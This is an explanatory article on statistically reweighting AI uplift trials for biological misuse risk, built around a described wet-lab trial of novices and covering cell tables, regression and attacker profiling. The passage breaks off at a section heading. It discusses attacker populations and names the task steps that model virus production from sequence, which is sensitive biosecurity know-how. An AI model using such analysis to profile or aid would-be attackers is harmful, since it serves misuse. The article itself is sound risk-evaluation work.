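# What participant data outsiders would need to reweight AI uplift trials

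## What an uplift trial measures and what reweighting does to it

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Researchers run these trials mainly to judge the risk of misuse, for example whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon they could not have made otherwise. They cannot experiment on real attackers, so they recruit volunteers and give them harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack. The result describes those volunteers, and an analyst who expects attackers to differ from them, such as by being better trained or more practised with AI, may want to recompute it for that different mix of people. This is called reweighting, and it requires information about the participants that research teams rarely publish.

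Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's success at a task. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups called arms. The control arm works with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the AI arm has the same tools plus the AI. Because the assignment is random, the arms should differ only by chance in talent, schooling and patience, so the researchers can attribute a difference in success to the AI. They report uplift as a difference or a ratio. If 10% of people succeed without the AI and 15% with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

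The uplift figure depends on the task as well as on the AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied beginners who worked at a computer for up to 13 hours. On one test about human pathogens, those with AI models scored roughly four times as high as those with only the internet. Laboratory bench work differs because much of it depends on practised manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of work. It notes that most earlier studies had tested whether AI helps people write plans and protocols, and that few public studies had tested whether it helps people carry them out.

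### The Active Site trial

The largest public attempt of that second kind comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods involved. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a control arm, which had only the internet, and 77 to an AI arm, which also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. All participants first received four hours of training in using such models.

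Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's main measure was success at all three, because a person who fails any one of them ends up without a virus. The other two tasks were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

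Five of the 76 people in the control arm and four of the 77 in the AI arm completed the core sequence. The table also includes Active Site's published success rates for single tasks and the ratios between the arms, which Hong and colleagues calculated.

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
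| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In the bottom row, two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore decided, after seeing the data, to fit one statistical model to all five tasks. It estimates an uplift factor of 1.42 on a "typical" task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). A modest benefit is the most likely reading, though a small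 harm remains possible.

The trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and the selection changed as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the eight weeks. Developers have since released newer models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an AI system can do for a beginner today. The trial is still a good example because of how its data are structured. It had two arms and several stages, very few volunteers succeeded at the final stage, and the researchers recorded the volunteers' backgrounds and summarised them in tables.

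### From the volunteers to another population

A covariate is a characteristic of a participant that is fixed before the trial starts, such as education, laboratory experience or skill with AI. If the size of the uplift changes with its value, it is an effect modifier. A covariate can predict success without being an effect modifier. In the Active Site trial, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did better at cell culture, but the score raised the odds of success by nearly the same factor in both arms (1.95 and 1.84 per standard deviation), so there is no sign that the AI multiplied the odds by more for people with higher scores. Whether a covariate is an effect modifier also depends on the scale used to measure uplift. An AI that doubled everybody's chances would add 5 percentage points for people who start at 5% and 20 points for people who start at 20%, so an analyst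 who measures uplift in percentage points has to treat the starting level as an effect modifier even though the ratio is constant.

Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) describe an everyday example in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, in which an experiment tests whether an AI assistant helps people find defects in computer code. Beginners benefit a lot from its suggestions, while an experienced reviewer finds many of them trivial. Because students are easy to recruit and senior engineers are busy and expensive, most participants are beginners, and the average result overstates how much the assistant would help the profession as a whole. The profession is the target population, the group the analyst wants to learn about. For a trial about weapons, the target population is a modelled group of attackers.

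An uplift trial's average effect can be misleading when the participants differ from the attackers. According to *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021), this error arises when the effect varies between people and the characteristics it varies with (effect modifiers) also influence who ends up in the study. If the AI helped everyone equally, or if the volunteers happened to have the same mix of effect modifiers as the attackers, the average would not need correcting.

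Where there is something to correct, the analyst sorts the participants into cells. A cell contains everyone who shares one combination of covariate values, say no laboratory experience and high AI skill. Within each cell the analyst subtracts the control arm's success rate from the AI arm's, which gives the uplift for that kind of person, then multiplies it by the share of the target population that belongs to the cell, and adds up the products:

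$$U_{\text{target}} = \sum_{c} q_c \,(a_c - b_c)$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of the target population in cell $c$, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the success rates of that cell's participants in the AI arm and the control arm. If both arms contain the same mix of people, the trial's own average is the same sum with the participants' shares in place of $q_c$. The shares $q_c$ come from the analyst's model of the attackers, and everything else has to come from the trial.

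An invented trial with 200 participants and two cells shows the effect.

| Cell | Control arm | AI arm | Uplift | Share of trial | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory experience | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 5 points | 80% | 25% |
| Some laboratory experience | 6 of 20 (30%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 25 points | 20% | 75% |

Over the whole trial, 14 of 100 people succeed without the AI and 23 of 100 with it, an uplift of 9 points. The formula gives the same result, 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 25 = 9. An analyst who believes that three in four attackers have some laboratory experience gets 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 25 = 20 points from the same 200 results. To calculate a ratio, the analyst reweights each arm and then divides. The target population would succeed 25% of the time without the AI and 45% of the time with it, a factor of 1.8. Averaging the two cells' ratios would wrongly give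 1.75.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The 9-point estimate depends mostly on the 160 people without experience, while the 20-point estimate depends mostly on the other 40, so the margin of error grows from about 10 points either way to about 22. Although the new estimate is more than twice as large, its interval still includes zero. Frattini and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where they had set the true effect themselves. A plain comparison of the arms gave an estimate that was far too high. Reweighting was about right on average over 50 runs, but its estimates varied more than those from a regression model fitted to each arm. The core sequence of the Active Site trial had nine successes in total, so most cells would have one success or none. An analyst would have to work with a single task, such as cell culture, or use a model that pools the tasks.

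Hong and colleagues also used cell culture to look for effect modifiers, because DNA assembly and the tasks after it had too few successes. They found none, but this is weak evidence that none exist. For each additional standard deviation of biology experience, the factor by which the AI changed the odds of success was an estimated 0.68 times as large, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.36. The AI may therefore have helped more experienced participants much less, or somewhat more. These participants were more experienced only relative to a group in which 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience.

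A reweighted figure is trustworthy only if two conditions hold. First, the recorded covariates must capture everything that both changes the uplift and differs between volunteers and attackers. If persistence does both but nobody measured it, weighting by laboratory experience leaves the error from persistence in place, and no calculation on the published data will reveal it. Second, every kind of attacker in the target population must have some counterpart in the trial. Frattini and colleagues say that no statistical method can recover the effect for a group with no chance of entering the sample. The Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice, so no choice of weights can turn its data into an estimate for trained virologists.

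Reweighting also leaves the rest of the experiment unchanged. Degtiar and Rose list differences in setting, treatment and outcome measures as further reasons why a result may not carry over, and most methods assume these don't differ. In the Active Site trial, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and barred participants from asking anyone for help. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials but could ask other people for help.

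### Which attackers matter

Studies define "novice" differently. Active Site's rule concerned hands-on practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, uses coursework. Its biology novices must have completed at least one college-level course in a suitable life science, and can have at most an unfinished degree in the field or equivalent experience. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), novices have less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home. A fair number of Active Site's volunteers might not qualify as novices under that last definition, since half of them came from biological fields.

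Developers sometimes choose volunteers to convince an audience rather than for their likeness to attackers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well a new model, Beam, and an existing one, Kimi K3, helped novices plan an attack. The developers chose the type of novice and the biological agent to provide "the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of stakeholders", and they concede that the result may not carry over to other threats. An outsider with a definite view of who is dangerous has no reason to accept a type of novice chosen on that basis.

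Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that evaluations routinely leave such assumptions unstated or inconsistent, and wants evaluators to specify them in advance, as medical researchers do when they register their analysis plans. He proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Reweighting can adjust for only the first two, because the other four describe an attacker's circumstances, which don't vary between participants in a trial like Active Site's, where each person works alone in the same laboratory for the same eight weeks.

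Analysts disagree about what level of knowledge poses the most danger. Some worry most about novices because people without training vastly outnumber people with it. If the wish to kill on a large scale is equally rare in both groups, most of those who have it are untrained. A lack of practical skill is largely what holds them back, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, and an AI that supplied the skill would enable many of them at once. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, adds a more practical reason in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He writes that how much novices can do unaided had been a major point of disagreement, and now that a trial has measured it, a later finding of, say, 15 points of uplift will be easier to interpret. Forecasters connect novice uplift with real danger, though loosely.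 In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial to go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Others think people with some expertise matter more. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, and that experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that their own result was weak because novices may not notice when the model is wrong. Past cases also support this view. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior biodefence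 researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Also, if trained people learn to exploit a new model first, a trial with novices will detect the risk late. Righetti himself writes that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, and he wants researchers to start piloting trials of expert uplift now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

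The evidence for this second view is thin. Chan and colleagues say only that trained users "may" benefit more, and the one estimate from the Active Site trial points slightly the other way, within a narrow range of near-beginners. In cybersecurity, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports no clear correlation between an attacker's capability and the increase in risk from AI, but its figures are estimates by human and simulated experts, not trial results.

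The two camps are partly arguing about different terms of the formula, so both can be right. The argument from numbers concerns the shares $q_c$, and the argument from better questions concerns the uplift within a cell, $a_c - b_c$. In the invented trial above, the uplift is 25 points for people with experience and 5 for people without. An analyst who thinks that 99% of would-be attackers have no experience still gets 5.2 points overall, about a quarter of what the colleague with the opposite view got. A count of successes also doesn't measure how much harm each would do. Chan and colleagues note that a state programme may gain little in relative terms, but that even a modest gain could matter more there because of its staff and equipment. They ask evaluators to report uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise, which would let readers who disagree about the attackers apply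 their own weights.

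## What form of data reweighting needs

A research team that wants readers to apply their own weights can release its results in one of five forms. The headline result is just the success rate in each arm. One-way tables break down participants or results by one covariate at a time. Regression coefficients summarise a statistical model that the team fits to its data. Their covariance matrix shows how uncertain each coefficient is and how strongly their errors are correlated. A cell table counts participants and successes for every combination of covariate values in each arm. Participant-level records have one row per person.

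Broadly, each step down this scale frees an outside analyst from an assumption.

| What the team releases | What an outsider can calculate | What the outsider has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Uplift for people like the volunteers | Attackers gain as much as volunteers do |
| One-way tables | Reweighted uplift for one covariate | Covariates don't combine in their effect on uplift |
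| Regression coefficients and covariance matrix | Predicted uplift, with a standard error, for any mix the model covers | The team chose the right model |
| Cell table | Reweighted uplift, with a standard error, for any mix of the cells | The team's categories and outcome |
| Participant-level records | The same with other categories, outcomes and models | The covariates that the team measured |

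### Headline results and one-way tables

An analyst who has only the headline result must assume that the uplift carries over to attackers unchanged, and must choose how to measure it, such as by the difference or the ratio between success rates. In the Active Site trial, the success rates at cell culture were 55% without AI and 69% with it. For attackers who would succeed 30% of the time without AI, the uplift would be 14 points if the difference carries over and 7 points if the ratio does, and the headline result gives no reason to prefer either figure.

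A one-way table of the participants' backgrounds at least shows how far the analyst is extrapolating from them to another group. Degtiar and Rose describe a simple measure of this, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by a standard deviation. They warn that a high value means heavy extrapolation, though the measure doesn't provide a new estimate. Active Site's volunteers averaged just under 5 on the 30-point scale of biology experience, with a standard deviation also a little under 5, so a group of attackers who average 15 would be more than two standard deviations away.

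Some one-way tables also give the successes in each arm for every value of the covariate. Such a table is enough for an analyst who thinks only one covariate matters, because it is then a cell table. With two covariates it can fail badly, as two invented trials show. Both trials sort people by laboratory experience and AI skill, with 25 people per cell in each arm. Their control arms are identical.

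| Laboratory experience | AI skill | Control arm, both trials | AI arm, trial A | AI arm, trial B | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 10% |
| None | High | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 10% |
| Some | Low | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 10% |
| Some | High | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 70% |

In trial A the AI adds 20 points for everyone. In trial B it adds 40 points for people who have exactly one of the two advantages, and nothing for people who have neither or both. The one-way tables for the two trials are nevertheless identical. Whether they split participants by laboratory experience or by AI skill, 20 of the 50 people in each group succeed in the AI arm and 10 of 50 in the control arm.

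In the target population in the last column, 70% of attackers have both advantages. For this population, trial A gives an uplift of 20 points and trial B gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.7 × 0 = 8 points. The standard errors are 9.1 and 8.2 points, so an analyst would report an interval of about 2 to 38 points for trial A and about −8 to 24 for trial B. These intervals overlap a good deal, but larger samples wouldn't solve the problem. A hundred times as many participants would reduce the standard errors to 0.9 and 0.8 points, and the two trials' one-way tables would still agree in every entry.

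The one-way tables also allow results far more extreme than those of trials A and B. Even if the analyst knows that every cell contains 25 people per arm, the tables are consistent with results for this target population ranging from an uplift of 56 points to a loss of 16. The analyst can get a single figure only by assuming that laboratory experience and AI skill make separate contributions to uplift that add together. This assumption gives 20 points for both trials, which is right for A but 12 points too high for B, and the analyst can't test it using the tables.

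### Regression coefficients

A fitted model can describe combinations of covariates, and it can use a continuous score without cutting it into categories. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals*, set out how to carry such a model over to another population. The analyst fits a regression to the trial, uses it to predict the outcome with and without treatment for each kind of person in the target population, and averages the predictions. In the notation used for cells, that is

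$$\hat U = \sum_c q_c\,\bigl[g_1(x_c;\hat\gamma) - g_0(x_c;\hat\gamma)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{d^{\top} V d}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the predicted chances of success with and without AI for a person with covariates $x_c$, $\hat\gamma$ is the list of coefficients and $V$ is their covariance matrix. The vector $d$ shows how much $\hat U$ changes when each coefficient changes slightly. The outsider needs no trial data beyond $\hat\gamma$, $V$ and an exact account of how the team coded the covariates.

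Many papers print a standard error for each coefficient but leave out the rest of $V$, which is needed to calculate the standard error of a reweighted estimate. In the invented trial used earlier to introduce reweighting, the AI added 5 points for people without laboratory experience and 25 for people with some. A regression would report this as a basic AI effect of 5 points (standard error 5.2) plus an extra 20 points for the experienced (standard error 16.0). For a target population in which 75% have experience, the uplift is 5 + 0.75 × 20 = 20 points. Treating the errors of the two coefficients as unrelated gives a standard error of 13.1 points, but the correct figure is 11.4. Both coefficients depend on the same inexperienced participants, so if chance makes the AI's effect look larger in that group, the first coefficient rises, the second falls, and the errors partly cancel. Only one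 covariance is missing here, but a model with ten coefficients has 45.

The drawback of this compactness is that the outsider has to rely on the team's model. Suppose trial B's team fits a linear regression that lets the AI's effect depend on laboratory experience and on AI skill, but leaves out the interaction between the two. The coefficients then imply an uplift of 20 points in every cell, and the outsider calculates 20 for a target population whose true figure is 8. In simulations by Dahabreh and colleagues, averaging a regression's predictions gave the most precise estimates of any method they tried, and weighting the participants gave far less precise ones, but they had specified every model correctly.

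Hong and colleagues published part of the data this method needs for cell culture. For each additional standard deviation of biology experience, the odds of success (successes per failure) were 1.21 times as high in the control arm and 0.82 times as high in the AI arm. By a rough calculation that assumes the average volunteer's chances match the overall success rates, someone one standard deviation above average, with a score of about 9 out of 30, would succeed about 60% of the time without AI and 64% with it. The uplift would fall from 14 points to between 4 and 5, but the published intervals for the two odds ratios imply a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. An outsider also can't extend the calculation to attackers with more experience of both biology and AI, because Hong and colleagues modeled each covariate separately, and adding the results would count any overlap between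 the two twice.

### Why the cell table can replace the records

When the covariates are fixed categories and the outcome is a single yes or no, an analyst who has the cell table can calculate exactly what an analyst with the records can. Let cell $c$ contain $n_c$ people in the AI arm, of whom $s_c$ succeed, and $m_c$ people in the control arm, of whom $t_c$ succeed. The success rates are then $a_c = s_c/n_c$ and $b_c = t_c/m_c$, and the table gives

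$$\hat U = \sum_c q_c\left(\frac{s_c}{n_c} - \frac{t_c}{m_c}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_c q_c^2\left(\frac{a_c(1-a_c)}{n_c} + \frac{b_c(1-b_c)}{m_c}\right)}$$

An analyst with the records would instead give each person a weight $w_i$, which is $q_c/n_c$ for people in the AI arm and $q_c/m_c$ for people in the control arm. With $y_i = 1$ for a success and 0 for a failure, the formulas are

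$$\hat U = \sum_{i \in \text{AI}} w_i y_i - \sum_{i \in \text{control}} w_i y_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,(y_i - \bar y_i)^2}$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the success rate among the people who share person $i$'s cell and arm.

We can check that the two pairs agree using the AI arm of one cell. Everyone there has the same weight, $q_c/n_c$, and $s_c$ of them have $y_i = 1$, so together they contribute $q_c s_c/n_c$ to the estimate. For the standard error, the $s_c$ people who succeed each differ from their group's average by $1-a_c$, and the others each differ by $a_c$. The squared differences add up to $n_c a_c(1-a_c)$. Multiplying by the squared weight, $q_c^2/n_c^2$, gives $q_c^2 a_c(1-a_c)/n_c$, the term in the table's formula. The control arm works the same way.

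An entry of "11 of 20" stands for eleven rows with a success and nine without, so anyone can rebuild the file of records from the table, except for the order of the rows. Any method that uses only cell, arm and outcome will therefore work on the table. (For the same reason, a table with very small cells is hardly more private than the records.) One such method is multilevel regression with post-stratification, which Degtiar and Rose recommend when the cells are small. It estimates each cell's outcome partly from similar cells, and the analyst then weights the estimates by the target shares.

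Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, point out that with categorical covariates, the usual way of weighting records amounts to estimating an effect in each cell and averaging the effects by each cell's share of the target population. They also compare using the intended split between arms, normally half and half, with using the split that actually occurred in each cell. The actual split gives the smaller variance in large trials, and the formulas above rely on it. A useful table therefore has to give the number of people in each arm of each cell, not just the total per cell.

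Neither the table nor the records can help where a cell is empty. If 2% of the people a trial recruits belong to some cell, and the arms have 76 and 77 members as in the Active Site trial, there is a 38% chance that at least one arm contains nobody from that cell. Colnet and colleagues show that the resulting bias shrinks exponentially as the trial grows, but that helps little with only 153 participants. Cells without successes cause a problem that is easier to miss. If nobody out of three succeeds in either arm, the formula gives that cell a standard error of zero, even though three failures don't prove that success is impossible. An analyst with sparse data should use a pooled model, and can fit it to the table.

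### What the table leaves out

An analyst can merge the cells of a published table but can't split them. If the Active Site team divided biology experience at a score of 10, the lower group would contain 84% of the participants, and an outsider could no longer distinguish people who had never held a pipette from people with a term or two of laboratory classes. Reweighting then couldn't correct for any difference in uplift between them. A finer table avoids this but leaves fewer participants in each cell, and every additional covariate can reduce precision. Colnet and colleagues derive the size of this effect. Suppose 20% of participants but 50% of attackers have a characteristic that has no bearing on success and is unrelated to the other covariates. Including it raises the variance by 56% in a large trial. Including a covariate that does change the uplift and is equally common in both groups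 improves precision instead. The possible loss of precision doesn't justify publishing a coarse table, because an analyst who considers a covariate irrelevant can add its cells together.

The table also limits outsiders to one outcome and one rule about whom to count. Active Site's main analysis includes everyone it randomised and counts the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025, against 0.059 for all participants). Analysts who think that attackers would be more persistent than volunteers might prefer this smaller group and would need a separate table for it. A table of final successes also omits that the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the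 22 steps into which Hong and colleagues divided the tasks. For a numerical outcome such as time or yield, each cell of the table would need an average and a standard deviation.

With the records, an analyst can also try several models and see whether they agree. Dahabreh and colleagues did this for a heart surgery trial in which only 780 of 2,099 eligible patients had agreed to randomisation. They estimated ten-year mortality among all eligible patients using weighting, regression and two methods that combine them. Each method gave about 18% with surgery and 20% without, which suggests that the choice of model had little effect on the result. Their covariates included age and several continuous measures of heart function, so a cell table would have allowed only a cruder version of this check.

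These losses matter less than they may seem to for a trial with about 150 participants, because such a trial could rarely support much finer estimates. The exception is losing the link between one outcome and another, which can change the sign of the result.

### Outcomes linked across stages

An attack requires someone to succeed at several stages, and success rates for each stage don't show how many people passed all of them. The Active Site trial is an example. The counts for single tasks below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

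| | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| DNA assembly | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | 12 of 77 (15.6%) |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |
| Product of the three rates | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Product of DNA assembly and virus production only | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Observed: passed all three | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |

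Slightly fewer people completed the sequence in the AI arm. An outsider with only the first three rows might multiply the rates and conclude that AI makes a person about 1.6 times as likely to complete it. Both products are also far below the actual completion rates.

Part of the error arises because the trial let participants attempt virus production only after they had succeeded at cell culture. Everyone who produced virus had therefore already passed cell culture, so multiplying by the cell culture rate counts that step twice. Leaving that rate out gives the products in the fifth row of the table, which are higher but still well below the observed rates. They still favour the AI arm, now by a factor of 1.3.

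The rest of the error arises because people who succeeded at DNA assembly also tended to succeed at virus production. In the control arm, five of the nine people who produced virus had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole arm. In the AI arm it was four of 14, compared with 16%. People who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others, and multiplying the rates ignores this. The product is the chance that three people, each drawn at random and given one task, would all succeed, so it doesn't describe one person doing all three tasks alone.

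The AI arm therefore had more people who produced virus, but a smaller share of them had assembled DNA (four of 14, compared with five of nine in the control arm). Chance could easily explain this gap, and selection might too. If the AI helped some less able people complete the earlier tasks, the AI arm's virus producers would be a weaker group on average, and comparing them with the control arm's would no longer be a randomised comparison. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that the prerequisites and the freedom to choose tasks obscure the AI's effect on any single task.

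They took some of this into account when they planned the trial. They expected 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the control arm to pass the three tasks, which multiply to 13%. They also assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, which raised the expected completion rate to 18.8%. After the trial, they compared models of all five tasks by cross-validation and chose one that gives each participant their own skill level, which nobody could fit to separate counts for each task.

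Without linked outcomes, an outsider can only set limits on how many people completed the whole sequence. Given the single-task counts and Active Site's rule about cell culture, that number could be anywhere from zero to nine in the control arm and zero to 12 in the AI arm, so the uplift could be anywhere from −12 to +16 points before any reweighting. If a team reports completion of the whole sequence as one more yes/no outcome, with its own cell table, an outsider can reweight that outcome exactly. To let analysts choose their own combination of stages, the team would have to count people by which tasks they passed. Three tasks produce eight pass/fail patterns, two of which the cell culture rule excludes. With four kinds of participant and two arms, the remaining six patterns make a table of 48 entries for 153 people, or about three people per entry.

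### Describing the attackers

Reweighting requires much less information about attackers than about trial participants. Dahabreh and colleagues explain that the method needs only covariates from the target population, while the treatment and outcome data can come from the trial. Even so, medical researchers usually work with individual records of actual patients from the target population. Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications*, say that the methods generally require individual covariate data for both the trial and the target population. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Inferences from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations*, say that the main methods all assume individual data for the target population.

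No such file exists for would-be bioterrorists, but an analyst can reweight without one by stating the share $q_c$ of each cell. Wang and colleagues describe a precedent from medicine, in which researchers reweighted a trial of HIV drugs with 1,156 participants by age, sex and race to match official estimates of the people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. In the original trial, the treated group's rate of AIDS or death was 0.51 times that of the control group (95% interval 0.33 to 0.77). After reweighting, the ratio was 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00).

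The standard error is too small when an analyst assumes the shares instead of estimating them. Colnet and colleagues find that estimating the shares from a sample of $m$ people adds a term to the variance, which in large samples is the variance of the uplift between cells divided by $m$. With assumed shares there is no $m$, so the formula omits this term, as if the guess were certain. It is therefore sensible to repeat the calculation with other shares, which takes seconds with a cell table.

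Sometimes an analyst can't even give shares for every combination, but can say what attackers are like on average. Drug companies have a similar problem when they compare their product with a competitor's. They hold the records of their own trial, while for the rival's trial they have only the averages in a published paper. Their solution is matching-adjusted indirect comparison. The company weights its own participants until their averages match the published ones, and then compares the two drugs as if the trials had recruited similar people. Person $i$, with covariates $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ik}$, gets the weight

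$$w_i = \exp(\alpha_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \alpha_k x_{ik})$$

and the company chooses the numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ so that the weighted average of every covariate equals its target. Of all the weightings that hit the targets, this one stays closest to equal weights, in a precise sense from information theory. For uplift trials, the analyst's description of attackers would take the place of the rival's published averages. The other side of the calculation still needs participant-level records, or a cell table if all the covariates are categories.

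Degtiar and Rose note that methods which rely on averages need additional assumptions, as trial B illustrates. Suppose the analyst specifies only that 80% of attackers have laboratory experience and 80% have high AI skill, as in the target population above. Trial B's participants are spread evenly over the four cells, so the two characteristics are unrelated among them, and the weighting keeps them unrelated. It gives the cells shares of 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%, which produces an uplift of 12.8 points. The correct answer, for shares of 10%, 10%, 10% and 70%, is 8 points. The method assumes that the two characteristics are related among attackers in the same way as among volunteers. In trial A, where everyone gains equally, this assumption doesn't change the result of 20 points.

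Averages can also hide attackers who have no counterpart in the trial. Attackers who average 8 on the biology scale might all score close to 8, in which case Active Site's volunteers could represent them. But they might also be a mix of complete beginners and trained biologists who score 25. Weighting to match the average would give the same estimate in both cases.

An analyst can deal openly with vagueness about the attackers, because the analyst would have to defend the choice of shares anyway. If 80% of attackers have laboratory experience and 80% have high AI skill, between 60% and 80% must have both, and trial B then gives an uplift between 0 and 16 points. The analyst can report that range or argue for a figure within it. Vagueness about the trial is harder to excuse, because the research team could have eliminated it by releasing 16 numbers: the participants and successes in each arm,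 for each of the four cells. With only one-way tables from the trial, the range ran from −16 to 56 points even with exact shares for the attackers.

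## Which participant characteristics would have to be recorded and released

A cell table can contain only characteristics that the research team measured, and each added characteristic splits the participants into smaller groups. In a trial with 153 people and two arms, three yes-or-no characteristics leave about ten people per entry, and four leave about five. The team therefore has to choose which characteristics to include. For each one, it can ask whether the characteristic plausibly changes the uplift, whether its distribution differs between volunteers and attackers, and whether anyone can say something about its value among attackers.

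A characteristic matters for reweighting only if it both affects the uplift and differs between trial participants and attackers. If nobody knows its distribution among attackers, an analyst can still try out different assumptions, as long as the released data include it.

The team has to judge before the trial which characteristics could plausibly change the effect, because the results will rarely show which ones do. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials like these, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing for the effect itself. For a trial the size of Active Site's, that means about 600 people.

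### Knowledge, skill and reasoning

Hands-on experience in the relevant field is the most important characteristic to include in the table. It could raise uplift, because experienced people notice a model's mistakes, or lower it, because they need less help. Trials with novices deliberately exclude people who have much of it, and case histories provide some information about past attackers' training. The team should record practical experience separately from theoretical knowledge, since an attacker may have one without the other.

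Proficiency with AI also plausibly changes the uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. One expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another separated two questions that people often confuse: how well people perform with AI now, and how well they would perform after a few more years of practice. Safety decisions often depend on the second. An analyst can roughly estimate this future performance by giving all the weight to the most proficient participants, but the estimate applies only to the models in the trial.

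Education is a cruder measure, and it probably affects uplift mainly through knowledge and reasoning ability, which a trial can measure directly. It is still worth including because records of attackers contain degrees and occupations, not scores on laboratory questionnaires. The field of study matters as much as the level, since a master's degree in accounting is little help with cell culture. The Active Site trial covers only part of the range of education levels. Of its 153 participants, 94 had spent at least a year at college without completing a degree, 22 had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate.

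Reasoning ability predicted success at cell culture in that trial, but there was no sign that it changed the AI's effect on the odds of success. It therefore matters mainly to analysts who measure uplift in percentage points. But nobody has test scores for attackers, so analysts can use it only to try out assumptions about attackers' reasoning ability.

### Persistence, resources and company

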